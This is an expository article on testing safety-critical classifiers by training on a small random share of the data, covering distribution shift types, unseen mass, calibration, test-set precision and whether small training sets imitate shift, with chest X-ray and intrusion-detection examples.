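# Testing Safety-Critical Classifiers by Training on a Small Share of the Data

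## Classifiers, data splits and distribution shift

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Most modern classifiers are built with machine learning, in which an algorithm, rather than a developer, derives the rule from examples whose correct classes, or labels, are already known. Developers then test the rule on examples they kept out of training. They usually train on most of the data, but some evaluators train on a tenth or less and test on the rest, to see how the classifier behaves on inputs its training did not prepare it for.

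A classifier is safety-critical when its mistakes can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. The European Union adopted a similar criterion when it amended its AI Act in 2026, revising the term "safety component" to cover only AI systems that could harm people's health and safety or their property.

A program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays is a clear example of a safety-critical classifier. Rafferty and Rajan (2025) point out in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* that an overlooked pneumonia can delay life-saving treatment, while a false alarm may mean needless antibiotics and extra cost. An intrusion detector sorts network traffic into ordinary and hostile, and on a power company's network, one attack mislabeled as ordinary may be enough to cause a blackout. A filter in front of a language model, the kind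 of AI system behind chatbots, sorts users' requests into harmless and harmful. Handling thousands of harmless requests correctly does not make up for letting through one request for help in building a weapon.

Strictly speaking, safety is a property of the whole system around the classifier. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) uses the word this way and calls the model's ability to avoid prediction errors "dependability". Tests on stored data measure only dependability. A hospital can use an error-prone classifier safely if a radiologist reads every film anyway.

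### Training set, test set and random split

The data for a classifier consist of records, each of which pairs an input $x$ (such as an X-ray image) with a label $y$ (pneumonia or no pneumonia). Developers divide the records into a training set, to which the algorithm fits the classifier, and a test set, which they don't use until the fitting is finished. Fitting usually means searching a large family of possible rules for the one with the smallest total error on the training set. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) warn in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* that a flexible rule can nearly memorise its training examples, including their quirks, so its score on those examples is too high, sometimes by a wide margin. Statisticians call this overfitting, and it is why developers keep a separate test set.

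The most common way to divide the records is a random split, which assigns each record to training or testing by chance. Medical images should be split by patient rather than by image, because two images of the same patient resemble each other, and a test image is easier to classify when a similar one is in the training set. Rafferty and Rajan, for instance, kept each patient's images together and put 80% of their data into training, 10% into a validation set for tuning and 10% into the test set.

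Behind the procedure lies an assumption: both sets come from one population. The population, written $P$, is the probability distribution from which the records come, as opposed to the finite pile of records in hand. What developers want to know is the error rate of the classifier $h$ on that population,

$$R_P(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}[h(x) \neq y],$$

that is, the probability that $h$ gives the wrong label to a fresh record from $P$. Nobody can compute this number directly, because nobody has $P$. The share of wrong answers on the test set estimates it, and does so without bias as long as the test records are independent draws from $P$ and played no part in the fitting. The estimate is also reasonably precise. If the true error rate is 5%, a test set of 1,000 records will typically miss it by about 0.7 percentage points.

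So a random split gives a fair estimate of how the classifier would do on more records from $P$, but no estimate for any other population.

### When the population changes

Let $Q$ be the population from which the inputs come once the classifier is in use. Distribution shift is a difference between $P$ and $Q$. (The term also covers a test set that evaluators deliberately take from a different population.)

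A pneumonia classifier can perform worse when it moves to another hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a patient-care network in Indiana. They trained neural networks at one place and tested them at the others. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen X-ray without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The network trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 on new patients there and 0.717 at NIH. The network trained at NIH scored 0.750 there and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana than where it was trained,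 but Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, too few to rule out a moderate drop.

The hospitals differed in several ways. To separate these differences, statisticians factor the joint distribution of inputs and labels as either $P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$ or $P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$ and ask which factor has changed.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs, $P(x)$, changes, but the probability of each label given the input, $P(y \mid x)$, does not. Patients averaged 63 years old at Mount Sinai and 47 at NIH. This would be covariate shift if a given film implied the same chance of pneumonia at both places and Mount Sinai just had more films of older chests. A flexible classifier with plenty of data may still perform well, since the relation it learned still holds. Dockès and colleagues show that a rigid classifier, such as a straight-line rule, can do badly because it fits well only where training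 examples were dense.

Label shift is a change in how common each class is, $P(y)$, while the films within each class look the same as before. Zech and colleagues found pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films and 1.2% of the NIH films. If nothing else had differed, Bayes' rule could have corrected an NIH classifier's predictions for Mount Sinai without retraining. The correction multiplies the predicted odds of pneumonia by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old ones, a factor of about 43. A film correctly assigned a 10% probability of pneumonia at NIH would have a probability of about 83% at Mount Sinai.

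Concept shift changes $P(y \mid x)$, so the same film calls for a different label. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) traces it to new diagnostic criteria, clinical guidelines or definitions of the outcome. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the running one. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code until April 2020, so the records of earlier patients show pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. A classifier fitted to those records would have kept reporting "pneumonia" for films that later records labelled COVID-19. There may also be some concept shift between the 2018 hospitals, because software extracted the NIH labels from written reports using hand-made rules, while human curators assigned the Indiana labels.

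Real distribution shifts are seldom of one type. Butler and colleagues consider mixed shifts more common than not in healthcare, and the data from the three hospitals also look mixed. A network could identify the source hospital from the film alone for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai films, so a classifier could use the hospital as a shortcut to predicting pneumonia. Ranking films only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gives an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai test set. The network that Zech and colleagues trained on both hospitals' films had an AUC of 0.931 on that set and 0.815 in Indiana, where the shortcut did not help.

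Shift is a relation between populations, while an out-of-distribution input is a single input of a kind that the training population does not contain or almost never produces. The NIH dataset held only frontal films, so a side view would be out-of-distribution for a network trained on it. The Indiana and Mount Sinai archives included side views, and Zech and colleagues trained extra networks to remove them. A population can also shift without producing any out-of-distribution input, for example when a hospital starts admitting more elderly patients.

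Definitions of "out-of-distribution" vary. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of lecture notes, defines the term by the training set rather than the population, so a dog breed missing from the training photographs counts as out-of-distribution however common it is in the street. The two definitions mostly agree when the training set is large, but they differ when it is very small, because a handful of records will miss many ordinary kinds of input by chance.

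### Uncertainty, calibration and rejection

Most classifiers assign a probability to each class, and the probability of the class they choose is their reported confidence. This confidence can be below 100% for two quite different reasons.

Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even for someone who knew the true distribution exactly. Some chest X-rays are compatible with both pneumonia and other conditions, and collecting more X-rays would not determine which condition an ambiguous one shows.

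Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the true distribution, which can happen because there is too little data, the model has the wrong form, or the population has shifted. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a classifier trained on 100 dogs and one cat, which fails on many cats and would improve with more pictures of them.

A classifier is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the observed frequency of correct predictions. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. Checking this requires many predictions, so it cannot be done for a single patient. Even well-calibrated confidence may not be useful. A classifier that always reported its overall accuracy as its confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help identify which predictions were wrong.

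Rejection means withholding a prediction judged unreliable and passing the case to a person or a fallback. In the simplest form, the operator sets a threshold and rejects predictions that fall below it. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two classifiers on NIH films and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the findings that one classifier reported were false alarms, and keeping only the more confident half of those findings lowered that to 42.1%. By their counts, about a third of the correct reports were in the discarded half, so a radiologist would still have had to read those films.

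### Why a high average is not enough

Accuracy on a random test set is an average over $P$, so it can hide a classifier's failure on an entire class. At NIH, where 1.2% of films show pneumonia, a program that always answered "no pneumonia" would be right 98.8% of the time and miss every patient who had it. In the children's X-rays in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026), 62.5% of the test films are positive, so a program that always answered "pneumonia" would be right 62.5% of the time. Medical studies therefore also report sensitivity, the share of true cases that the classifier catches, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that it clears.

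*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) compares the error rates of classifiers with the failure rates that industrial safety standards tolerate. In aviation, these range from roughly one failure in a thousand hours, for the least critical functions, to one in a billion. A classifier that handles ten images a second makes 36 million decisions in a thousand hours, so even the most lenient of these levels would require an accuracy of about 0.99999997. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because not every wrong label causes the system to fail and engineers can build reliable systems from less reliable parts, as Lohn acknowledges. Still, a test set of ordinary size is too small to verify such low error rates. To be 95% confident that an error rate is below one in a million, one needs about three million independent test cases without a mistake.

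All this holds even if the population never changes, but when it does, the home score can mislead in ways that are hard to predict. At Stanford, the AUC of one of Chapagai and colleagues' classifiers, averaged over eight findings, fell only from 0.857 to 0.824. Yet with the decision threshold chosen at NIH, its sensitivity to oedema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. The classifier could still rank the films but had almost stopped reporting the condition. Rafferty and Rajan found that the ranking itself became much worse. Their seven networks, trained on films from a Spanish hospital, had AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94 there and 0.53 to 0.65 at Stanford. Neither study's home test set could have revealed the problem in advance. Differences in labelling may explain part of the contrast between the two studies, since Chapagai and colleagues had radiologists' consensus labels at the new hospitals,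 while Rafferty and Rajan relied mostly on labels that software had extracted from reports.

The obvious remedy is to test on data from $Q$, but those data are often unavailable, for example because a new hospital has not shared its films or an attack has not yet been written. Evaluators can still divide the dataset they have differently. If they train on a twentieth of it, the test set will hold many cases unlike anything in training, which at least resembles the situation at a new hospital. But both parts still come from $P$. Dockès and colleagues write that dataset shift "is not a small-sample issue", and Butler and colleagues observe that models trained on very large datasets suffer from it too. It is therefore unclear whether shrinking the training set can stand in for a change of population.

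## How the test is run and why people use it

The test is simple. A small-training split usually divides one dataset at random, with a small share going to training and the rest to testing.

### The procedure

The evaluator first chooses the training fraction $f$, then trains the classifier on $fn$ of the $n$ records and tests it on the other $(1-f)n$. With 10,000 chest X-rays and $f = 0.1$, the classifier trains on 1,000 and is tested on 9,000. The same fraction can make the test much easier or harder depending on the size of the dataset. In *Canonical Correlation Forests*, Rainforth and Wood (2015) trained classifiers on a tenth of each of 37 datasets. A tenth was about 24,500 examples in a set of 245,057 pixels to be sorted into skin and non-skin, but only ten in a set of 101 zoo animals in seven classes. In *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, Detavernier and De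 Bock (2026) instead fixed the number of training records at 50, 100 or 200. Fifty records are less than 2% of their largest datasets and a third of their smallest.

The evaluator then draws the training examples. A plain random draw can miss rare classes entirely. One of Rainforth and Wood's datasets has 400 photographs of 40 people, ten of each. A random tenth would miss about 14 people, and the classifier could not name them. A stratified draw, which takes the same share from every class, would include one photograph of each person. Stratifying makes the results steadier, but the evaluator may have shrunk the training set to create unfamiliar cases, and stratifying removes some of them.

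Related records, such as the images of one patient, should all go on the same side of the split. For the same reason, *On using Machine Learning Algorithms for Motorcycle Collision Detection* (2024) divides its data by whole simulations. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tests intrusion detectors, and its basic random split assigns flows (records of network connections) individually, so flows from one attack session can fall on both sides. Shrinking the training share doesn't fix this. If a dataset has only a few dozen sessions, a thousand random training flows will probably include some from most of them, and many supposedly unfamiliar test flows will closely resemble a flow in training.

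Before training, the evaluator fixes the rules for tuning, which means choosing settings such as the decision threshold. Mistakes are easy to make with small training splits, because training records are scarce and it is tempting to tune on some of the plentiful labelled test records. Rainforth and Wood avoided the problem by keeping default settings. They also repeat a warning about a survey of 179 classifiers, in which tuning on the full datasets, including the test records, inflated the tuned classifiers' scores. Detavernier and De Bock tuned one of their two classifier types within the training set. They set aside a fifth of it at a time to compare settings, then retrained on all of it with the best one.

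A compromise is to split the test set, using one part for tuning and the other for testing. *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) used 20% of the test set to choose the decision threshold and the other 80% for testing. In the X-ray example, though, this would mean tuning on 1,800 labelled films after training on 1,000, so the evaluator could no longer say that the classifier had learned from a tenth of the data.

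Training then goes ahead as usual, except that neural networks may need more epochs. An epoch is one pass through the training set, so a network that trains for a fixed number of epochs on fewer records also gets fewer updates. It may then do badly because it stopped training early rather than because it saw too little data. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025), a study of fault detection in bearings, corrected for this by raising the number of epochs from 600 to 900 when the training set shrank from 36 signals to 24, so the network still processed 21,600 samples.

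Finally, the evaluator tests the classifier on all the remaining data and repeats the process with a new draw, since a single small training set may give an unusually good or bad result by chance. Detavernier and De Bock averaged 7 draws for each condition, the intrusion-detection evaluators ran 20, and the bearing engineers used 100 splits. The spread between draws is worth reporting along with the average. The worst draw is also worth reporting, because a developer who has only a small dataset gets just one draw.

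### Inverted cross-validation

Random draws use the data unevenly. After ten independent draws of a tenth of the data, about 35% of the records have never been in a training set. Cross-validation avoids this. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes the ordinary version, in which the evaluator divides the data into $k$ equal parts called folds, trains on $k-1$ of them, tests on the remaining one, and rotates until every record has been a test case exactly once.

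Rainforth and Wood inverted ordinary ten-fold cross-validation. They trained on one fold and tested on the other nine, rotating through all ten, so each record was used once for training and nine times for testing. They did this for 15 different partitions of the data, which makes 150 runs for each method on each dataset. Within a partition, the training sets share no records, whereas any two training sets in the ordinary version share eight-ninths of theirs. The results therefore show how much a classifier depends on the particular small sample it learned from. However, the test sets overlap, and the 150 results are far from independent.

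They ran the exercise to study "datasets containing few data points relative to the complexity of the underlying structure", not distribution shift. They had invented the canonical correlation forest, a group of decision trees whose splits combine several measurements, and wanted to see how well it performed with scarce data. It still outperformed most rival forests.

Generalized cross-validation, from *Seer* (2026), is a useful related method. The evaluator holds out one fold, draws a training set of the desired size from the other folds, and repeats this for each fold, so that at every training size each record is a test case exactly once. This works well for a learning curve, which plots test error against the number of training examples. The drawback is that each classifier is tested on only one fold.

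### What researchers give as their reason

Very few papers appear to say explicitly that they train on a small share of the data to imitate a shifted population. Preprints on medicine, intrusion detection, fault detection, driving and harmful-content filtering seem to contain no examples of evaluators using a small random share alone for this purpose, though medical journals may contain some.

Detavernier and De Bock compare ways of telling which of a classifier's predictions to trust. They limited the training data to create high epistemic uncertainty, reasoning that a small sample may not represent its population. They then added distribution shift separately, by replacing each feature value in the training data with a different one with a probability of 0, 10 or 20%. This second step suggests that they did not regard a small sample as a shift in itself. *Robustness quantification* (2025)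 likewise treats an unrepresentative training set and a changed population as two distinct problems.

Other researchers shrink the training set to see how uncertainty estimates change. Valdenegro-Toro (2021) did this for image classifiers in *Exploring the Limits of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Low-Shot Settings*. *A Comparative Study between Bayesian and Frequentist Neural Networks* (2019) concerns a regression task, predicting how long a machine will run before it fails. *SEVI* (2026), which presents a method for robots that learn by trial and error, trained a safety model on 20, 100 or 200 failed attempts in one region of a task and tested each version on the same 50 other failures from that region. Because only the amount of training data changed, the researchers could attribute the change in uncertainty to it.

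*FISHER* (2025), which presents a general model for industrial signals, tested a range of training shares because 12 of its 13 fault-diagnosis datasets have no official split and earlier researchers had divided them in various ways. It used ten splits at each share. Scores at one fixed share correlated strongly with scores over the whole range, so the paper concluded that a fixed share was good enough for comparing models.

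| Work | Task | Training data | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainforth and Wood | 37 general classification datasets | 10% of records | Few records for the complexity of the structure |
| Detavernier and De Bock | 14 general datasets, some medical | 50, 100 or 200 records | To raise epistemic uncertainty |
| Valdenegro-Toro | Classifying images of clothing and everyday objects | Subsamples of various sizes | Unclear how uncertainty methods depend on training set size |
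| *A Comparative Study between Bayesian and Frequentist Neural Networks* | Predicting time to machine failure | Down to 12.5% of the training data | To relate data quantity to epistemic uncertainty |
| *SEVI* | Safety model for a robot | 10%, 50% or 100% of 200 failures | To check that uncertainty reflects limited data |
| *FISHER* | Diagnosing machine faults | 5% to 95% of records | To remove the effect of choosing one share |

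Researchers who want a distribution shift usually build one deliberately. *SafeShift* (2023), on predicting the movements of road users, uses the 20% of scenes with the highest safety-risk scores as its shifted test set and a random split as the comparison without shift. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* holds out whole families of attacks, and *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) restricts which language-model failures its monitors can learn from. Even *SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues), which presents a monitor for detecting when field data differ from training data, uses ordinary ten-fold cross-validation on its artificial benchmarks.

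Some engineers would consider a set of unfamiliar test cases a defect. *A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures* (2025) counts a split as adequate only if the training and test features have similar distributions and the test points are neither suspiciously close to the training data nor too far from it. A very small random training set could easily fail the last condition because it leaves many test points far from any training data. The disagreement is partly about purpose, since the aircraft engineers wanted an error estimate that represents the model's performance well, whereas someone who uses a small training set to look for failures wants those distant points.

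### The case for a small training share

The most obvious advantage of the test is that it requires no new data. *ControlledShifts* (2026), another driving benchmark, lists this as a benefit of re-splitting existing data, and adds that format and quality stay fixed, so only the induced shift varies. A random small-training split also avoids data collection, but the second benefit doesn't carry over, because the benchmark's designers selected test scenes by their characteristics rather than at random.

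A small training set also makes more of the test cases unfamiliar. Suppose one type of attack makes up one record in 2,000. A random training set of 9,000 records will miss it about 1% of the time, and one of 1,000 records about 61% of the time. But the missing types are random, and the evaluator may not know which they are if the only label is "attack". *Jev-IDS* (2026), a study of intrusion detection with few labels, uses an old dataset partly because it separates known from new attack types. Of the 1,126 attacks in its test set, 300 were of types absent from the training pool. In *Beyond Random Split for Assessing Statistical Model Performance* (2022), also on network security, Catania, Guerra and colleagues prefer splits that guarantee the inclusion of rare or unusual examples, arguing that random splits can give a misleading error estimate.

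A classifier makes more mistakes with less training, so the evaluator has errors to study. On one of Rainforth and Wood's datasets, which describes 1,372 genuine and forged banknotes, their forest made no errors in ordinary cross-validation and about eight per run in the inverted version. Eight errors are enough for an evaluator to start looking for what the misread notes have in common, though a better-trained classifier may not have difficulty with the same notes.

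The best reason to train on a small share of the data, where it applies, is that real safety data are scarce. *Uncertainty-Aware Artificial Intelligence for Gear Fault Diagnosis in Motor Drives* (2024) points out that faults are risky to produce in a laboratory and that a network with few examples of them can easily be overconfident. If a factory will have only five recorded faults when it installs a detector, training on five faults reproduces its situation, and the test need not be justified as a stand-in for distribution shift.

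The evaluator still needs faults to test on. A real dataset of 10,000 records with a fault rate of 0.5% has 50 faults, so training on 10% of the records leaves about 45 faults for testing. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) avoids this shortage by using generated data. It trains detectors on 1,000 to 10,000 cases at the same fault rate, or 5 to 50 faults, and tests them on 40,960 cases, half of them faulty. This gives a precise measure of how many faults a detector catches. But faults are far more common in the test set than in the training data or a factory, so the share of alarms that are correct would be much lower in the factory than in the test.

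### How much precision a large test set buys

The remaining reason for training on a small share of the data is that it leaves more for testing. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, list the failure rates that an international safety standard allows. For parts that operate only on demand, these range from one failure in 10 uses at the lowest safety level to one in 10,000 at the highest. They conclude that performance estimates need small error bounds, which require many test cases. The motorcycle engineers kept half their data for testing because the application was safety-critical and they wanted to cover a broad range of scenarios. *A method to assess trustworthiness of machine coding at scale* (2023), a paper about software that categorises written responses, used a smaller training set in a few analyses because more data was needed for testing.

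For one trained classifier with true error rate $R$, the standard error of the measured rate on $m$ independent test cases is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{m}}.$$

If the error rate $R$ is 0.5% and there are 10,000 records, the usual 90/10 split gives 1,000 test cases, about 5 expected errors and a standard error of 0.22 percentage points, nearly half of $R$. Reversing the split gives 9,000 test cases, about 45 expected errors and a standard error of 0.07 points, which is a third as large because there are nine times as many test cases.

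A larger test set can support a stronger safety claim. If a classifier makes no errors on $m$ cases, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about $3/m$, which is 0.3% for 1,000 cases and 0.03% for 9,000. If each wrong label counts as one failure on demand, the larger test would support a claim to the standard's second-highest level, one failure in 1,000 uses, but the smaller test would not.

The comparison overstates the benefit of the small-training split, because it assumes that the error rate stays at 0.5% when the training set shrinks. If it rises to 2%, the standard error on 9,000 cases is 0.15 points, only a third less than the original 0.22. The trade-off is clearer for rare classes. At the NIH hospital's pneumonia rate of 1.2%, 1,000 films contain about 12 with pneumonia and 9,000 contain about 108. If the classifier catches 80% of pneumonia cases, testing on 9,000 films instead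 of 1,000 reduces the standard error of that figure from about 12 points to 4. But it also leaves the classifier about 12 pneumonia films to learn from instead of 108.

There is a further limit. The formula treats the classifier as fixed, so it describes the luck of the test set and leaves out the luck of the training set. Let $S$ be the training set, $R_S$ the true error rate of the classifier it produces, and $\hat{R}$ the measured rate. Over repeated draws of both sets,

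$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{R}) = \mathbb{E}_S\!\left[\frac{R_S(1-R_S)}{m}\right] + \operatorname{Var}_S(R_S).$$

A larger test set shrinks the first term and does nothing to the second, which often grows when the training set is small.

In inverted cross-validation on the banknotes, the forest's error averaged 0.64%, with a standard deviation of 0.57 percentage points between runs. A test set of about 1,235 notes would by itself produce a spread of only about 0.23 points, so it accounts for at most about a sixth of the variance (0.23²/0.57²). The rest comes from which tenth of the notes the forest learned from and from the randomness in growing its trees. An error bar of 0.23 points from a single run would therefore be correct for that particular forest, but would badly understate how much the result could change with another training sample. In astronomy, *DeepShadows* (2020) separately assesses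 the uncertainty from the finite test set and from the random division of the data.

Ordinary cross-validation further weakens the precision argument. It tests all 10,000 records over its ten rounds, so its pooled error rate also has a standard error of roughly 0.07 points, and every classifier trains on nine-tenths of the data. Because the pooled rate is an average over ten classifiers, it cannot replace a large test of one particular classifier. An evaluator who needs a precise error rate for a single classifier, and cannot get more data, has to take records away from its training, but someone who wants to know how well the training method works can usually leave the training set large.

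## Is a small random sample a shifted distribution?

Training on a small random share of a dataset does not create a distribution shift, but it leaves the classifier without examples of many ordinary kinds of input. The resulting errors can look like the effects of a shift.

### Why a random split cannot create a shift

Suppose the $n$ records of a dataset are independent draws from a population $P$. A random split assigns records without regard to their contents, so if a fraction $f$ goes to training, the training set is $fn$ independent draws from $P$ and the test set is the other $(1-f)n$. Distribution shift is a difference between the populations that the training and test data come from, and here both come from $P$. The fraction $f$ changes only the size of each set, so there is no shift whether the training share is 90%, 10% or 1%. Dockès and colleagues say the same of random splits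 in general.

Once the pool is fixed, the training and test sets are not independent, because a record that goes into training is missing from the test set. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, showed that this dependence can matter a great deal when each test set is a single record. Taking out a positive record slightly lowers the average label of the rest. A dummy predictor that ignores the inputs and returns the negative of the average training label therefore ranks the test records perfectly, with an AUC of 1. When they held out 100 records at a time from datasets of 250 to 300, the dummy's AUC fell to 0.55.

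The effect on the test set is slight when the training split is small. If pneumonia is two percentage points more common in a random tenth than in the whole pool, it is only 0.22 points less common in the rest. The problem arises mainly when evaluators pool predictions from different folds into one score. It is a dependence between samples, which can exist without any difference between populations.

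### Sampling discrepancy

Two samples from one population still differ by chance. If a measurement has variance $\sigma^2$ in the population, the gap between its training average and its test average has a mean of zero and a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{fn} + \frac{\sigma^2}{(1-f)n} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n f(1-f)}.$$

In a pool of 10,000 films with a pneumonia rate of 1.2%, the rate in a random tenth typically differs from the rate in the rest by about 0.36 percentage points.

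The formula gives the same value for $f = 0.1$ and $f = 0.9$. If a chance gap of this size counted as a distribution shift, the usual 90/10 split would be just as shifted as its reverse. An unrepresentative small sample distorts the measured score when it is used for testing and the classifier itself when it is used for training.

The gap can be large in small datasets. In *Beyond Random Partitioning*, Liu, Ottesen and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 149 patients with brain MRI scans into 105 for training, 22 for tuning and 22 for testing. The average peak brightness of the scans was 1.40 in the training set and 1.88 in each of the other two, a gap of 34%, which they describe as "effectively simulating an artificial dataset shift". They then grouped the patients into four clusters by brightness and follow-up pattern and split each cluster among the three sets in the same proportions, which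 cut the gap to about 2%.

This is good evidence that a random split can produce badly mismatched sets, though the example is extreme. Only about one random split in a thousand would leave so large a gap between 105 patients and the other 44, judging by the standard deviations Liu and colleagues report. They also leave open whether balancing the sets improves evaluations, and they acknowledge that it doesn't address shift that appears after deployment.

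A classifier trained on those 105 patients would be tested on brighter scans than it was trained on, as might also happen at a hospital with a different scanner. But reshuffling the patients could reverse the difference in brightness, and over many shuffles the difference would average out to zero. With a scanner that produced brighter images, the difference would be in the same direction every time.

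### Unseen mass

Uneven averages are a smaller problem than missing types. Suppose every input belongs to one of many types, such as a particular combination of disease, patient build and camera angle, and type $s$ has probability $p_s$ in the population. The chance that one random draw is not of type $s$ is $1-p_s$, so the chance that $n$ independent draws all miss it is $(1-p_s)^n$. (From here on, $n$ is the number of training records.) A new input is of type $s$ with probability $p_s$. Multiplying the two and adding up over all types gives the expected probability that a new input is of a type absent from training:

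$$\mathbb{E}[U_n] = \sum_s p_s (1-p_s)^n.$$

$U_n$ is the unseen mass. *The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011) gives this formula.

With $K$ equally likely types, the sum simplifies to $(1-1/K)^n$, or roughly $e^{-n/K}$. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the same approximation. If there are 1,000 such types and a pool of 10,000 records, training on 90% of the pool leaves about 0.01% of new inputs without a training example of their type. Training on 10% leaves about 37%, and training on 1% leaves about 90%.

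Real types are rarely equally common, so the table adds a population in which ten common types share half the probability and 1,000 rare types share the other half. The last column is for a type that never appears in the training population but makes up 5% of the inputs in use.

| Training records | Unseen mass, 1,000 equally likely types | Unseen mass, 10 common and 1,000 rare types | Unseen share from a type with zero training probability |
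|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 0.01% | 0.6% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 30% | 5% |
| 100 | 90% | 48% | 5% |

Unseen mass depends on the number of training records rather than the fraction of the pool they make up. With the 1,000 equally likely types, training on a tenth of a pool of 100,000 would therefore leave only about 0.005% unseen.

The result also depends little on which records the evaluator draws, as long as there are enough. Berend and Kontorovich quote a bound of $2e^{-n\varepsilon^2}$ on the probability that the unseen mass differs from its expected value by $\varepsilon$ or more. With 1,000 training records, the chance of a difference of ten percentage points or more is below one in 10,000.

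An evaluator who can name the types doesn't need to know their probabilities. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines the Good–Turing estimator as the fraction of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once. In the example with 1,000 equally likely types and 1,000 training records, about 368 records would be the only one of their type, so the estimate would be 37%, which is correct. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) tested the estimator on two artificial populations of 100 types, one with equal probabilities and one with steeply falling probabilities, and it was close to the true value in both. In practice, X-rays don't come with a list of types, and the estimate changes with how finely someone divides them.

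One example of a type is often not enough either. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to types with fewer training examples than some minimum. Suppose the minimum is five. In the example with equally likely types, about 5% of new inputs belong to types below the minimum when the classifier trains on 9,000 records, and more than 99% do when it trains on 1,000.

Treating a small random sample as a kind of shift has some merit. A classifier that has never seen the types behind 37% of its test cases is much like a classifier at a new hospital, and those inputs even count as out-of-distribution under Valdenegro-Toro's training-set definition. But every finite training set misses something. If missing types were enough for a shift, nearly every test in machine learning would be a test under shift, and the word would no longer separate the problems that more data can solve from those it can't.

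### Types the training population never produces

If $p_s = 0$, then $(1-p_s)^n = 1$ for every $n$, so no sample from that population will contain the type, however large the sample is. The NIH archive had no side-view X-rays, so ten times as many films from it would still contain none.

The formula for unseen mass needs only a small change to cover both situations. Let $q_s$ be the probability of type $s$ in the population where the classifier is tested or used. The expected share of inputs whose type is missing from training is then

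$$\sum_s q_s (1-p_s)^n.$$

Shrinking the training set at random lowers $n$ but leaves $q_s$ equal to $p_s$, whereas a distribution shift makes $q_s$ differ from $p_s$ whatever $n$ is. Either can produce a large unseen share, but more records from the same source will eliminate that share only when the cause is a small sample.

Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, ran an experiment close to the zero-probability case. They used an image generator that turns points in an abstract space into realistic pictures. They drew training images from one half of a sphere in that space, then tested classifiers on images from a half-sphere rotated away from the first, so part of the test region never supplied training images. Accuracy fell as the overlap between the two half-spheres shrank. Doubling the number of training images left the drop basically unchanged, because the extra images came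 from the same half-sphere.

A distribution can shift even when no type of input has zero probability in training. For example, a type might make up one in a million inputs in the training distribution but 5% of the inputs in use. A training set of 10,000 records would have a 99% chance of missing it, and it would take about three million records to have a 95% chance of including it. More data would solve the problem in principle, but nobody collecting X-rays at one hospital will get three million of them.

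*SHIFT15M* (Kimura, Nakamura and Saito, 2021) describes the usual statistical correction for covariate shift, which weights each training record by its input's probability in the test population divided by its probability in the training population. After a random split, the correct weight is 1 for every record, however small the training set, so there is nothing to correct. By contrast, if a type of input has zero probability in training, the correction can't account for it because there are no records of that type to weight.

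### Training a classifier to tell the two parts apart

Evaluators often don't know how a split was made, but they can use a second classifier to check whether its two sides differ. They pool the records, relabel each one "training" or "test", fit the classifier on some of them to predict the new label, and score it on the rest. If the two sides come from one population, the classifier should do no better than chance, which is an AUC of 0.5. Accuracy is a poor measure here because always answering "test" on a 10/90 split is right 90% of the time.

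Missing types would not raise the score on a small-training split, because the split assigned each record separately. Suppose all ten records of some type went to the test side. A classifier that sees eight of them could learn that this type means "test", but knowing where those eight went doesn't help predict where the other two went. The rule would not beat chance on records held back from the fitting, even when the types missing from training account for 37% of the probability.

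*Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* applied this check to a popular set of children's chest X-rays that has an official training and test split. The study passed the X-rays through a network trained on ordinary photographs and fitted a simple classifier to the resulting features.

| Comparison | AUC for telling the two sides apart |
|---|---|
| Official training films and official test films | 0.697 |
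| The same, normal films only | 0.898 |
| The same, pneumonia films only | 0.664 |
| The study's own training and validation films, divided by patient | 0.542 |
| Official sides with their labels shuffled | 0.503 |

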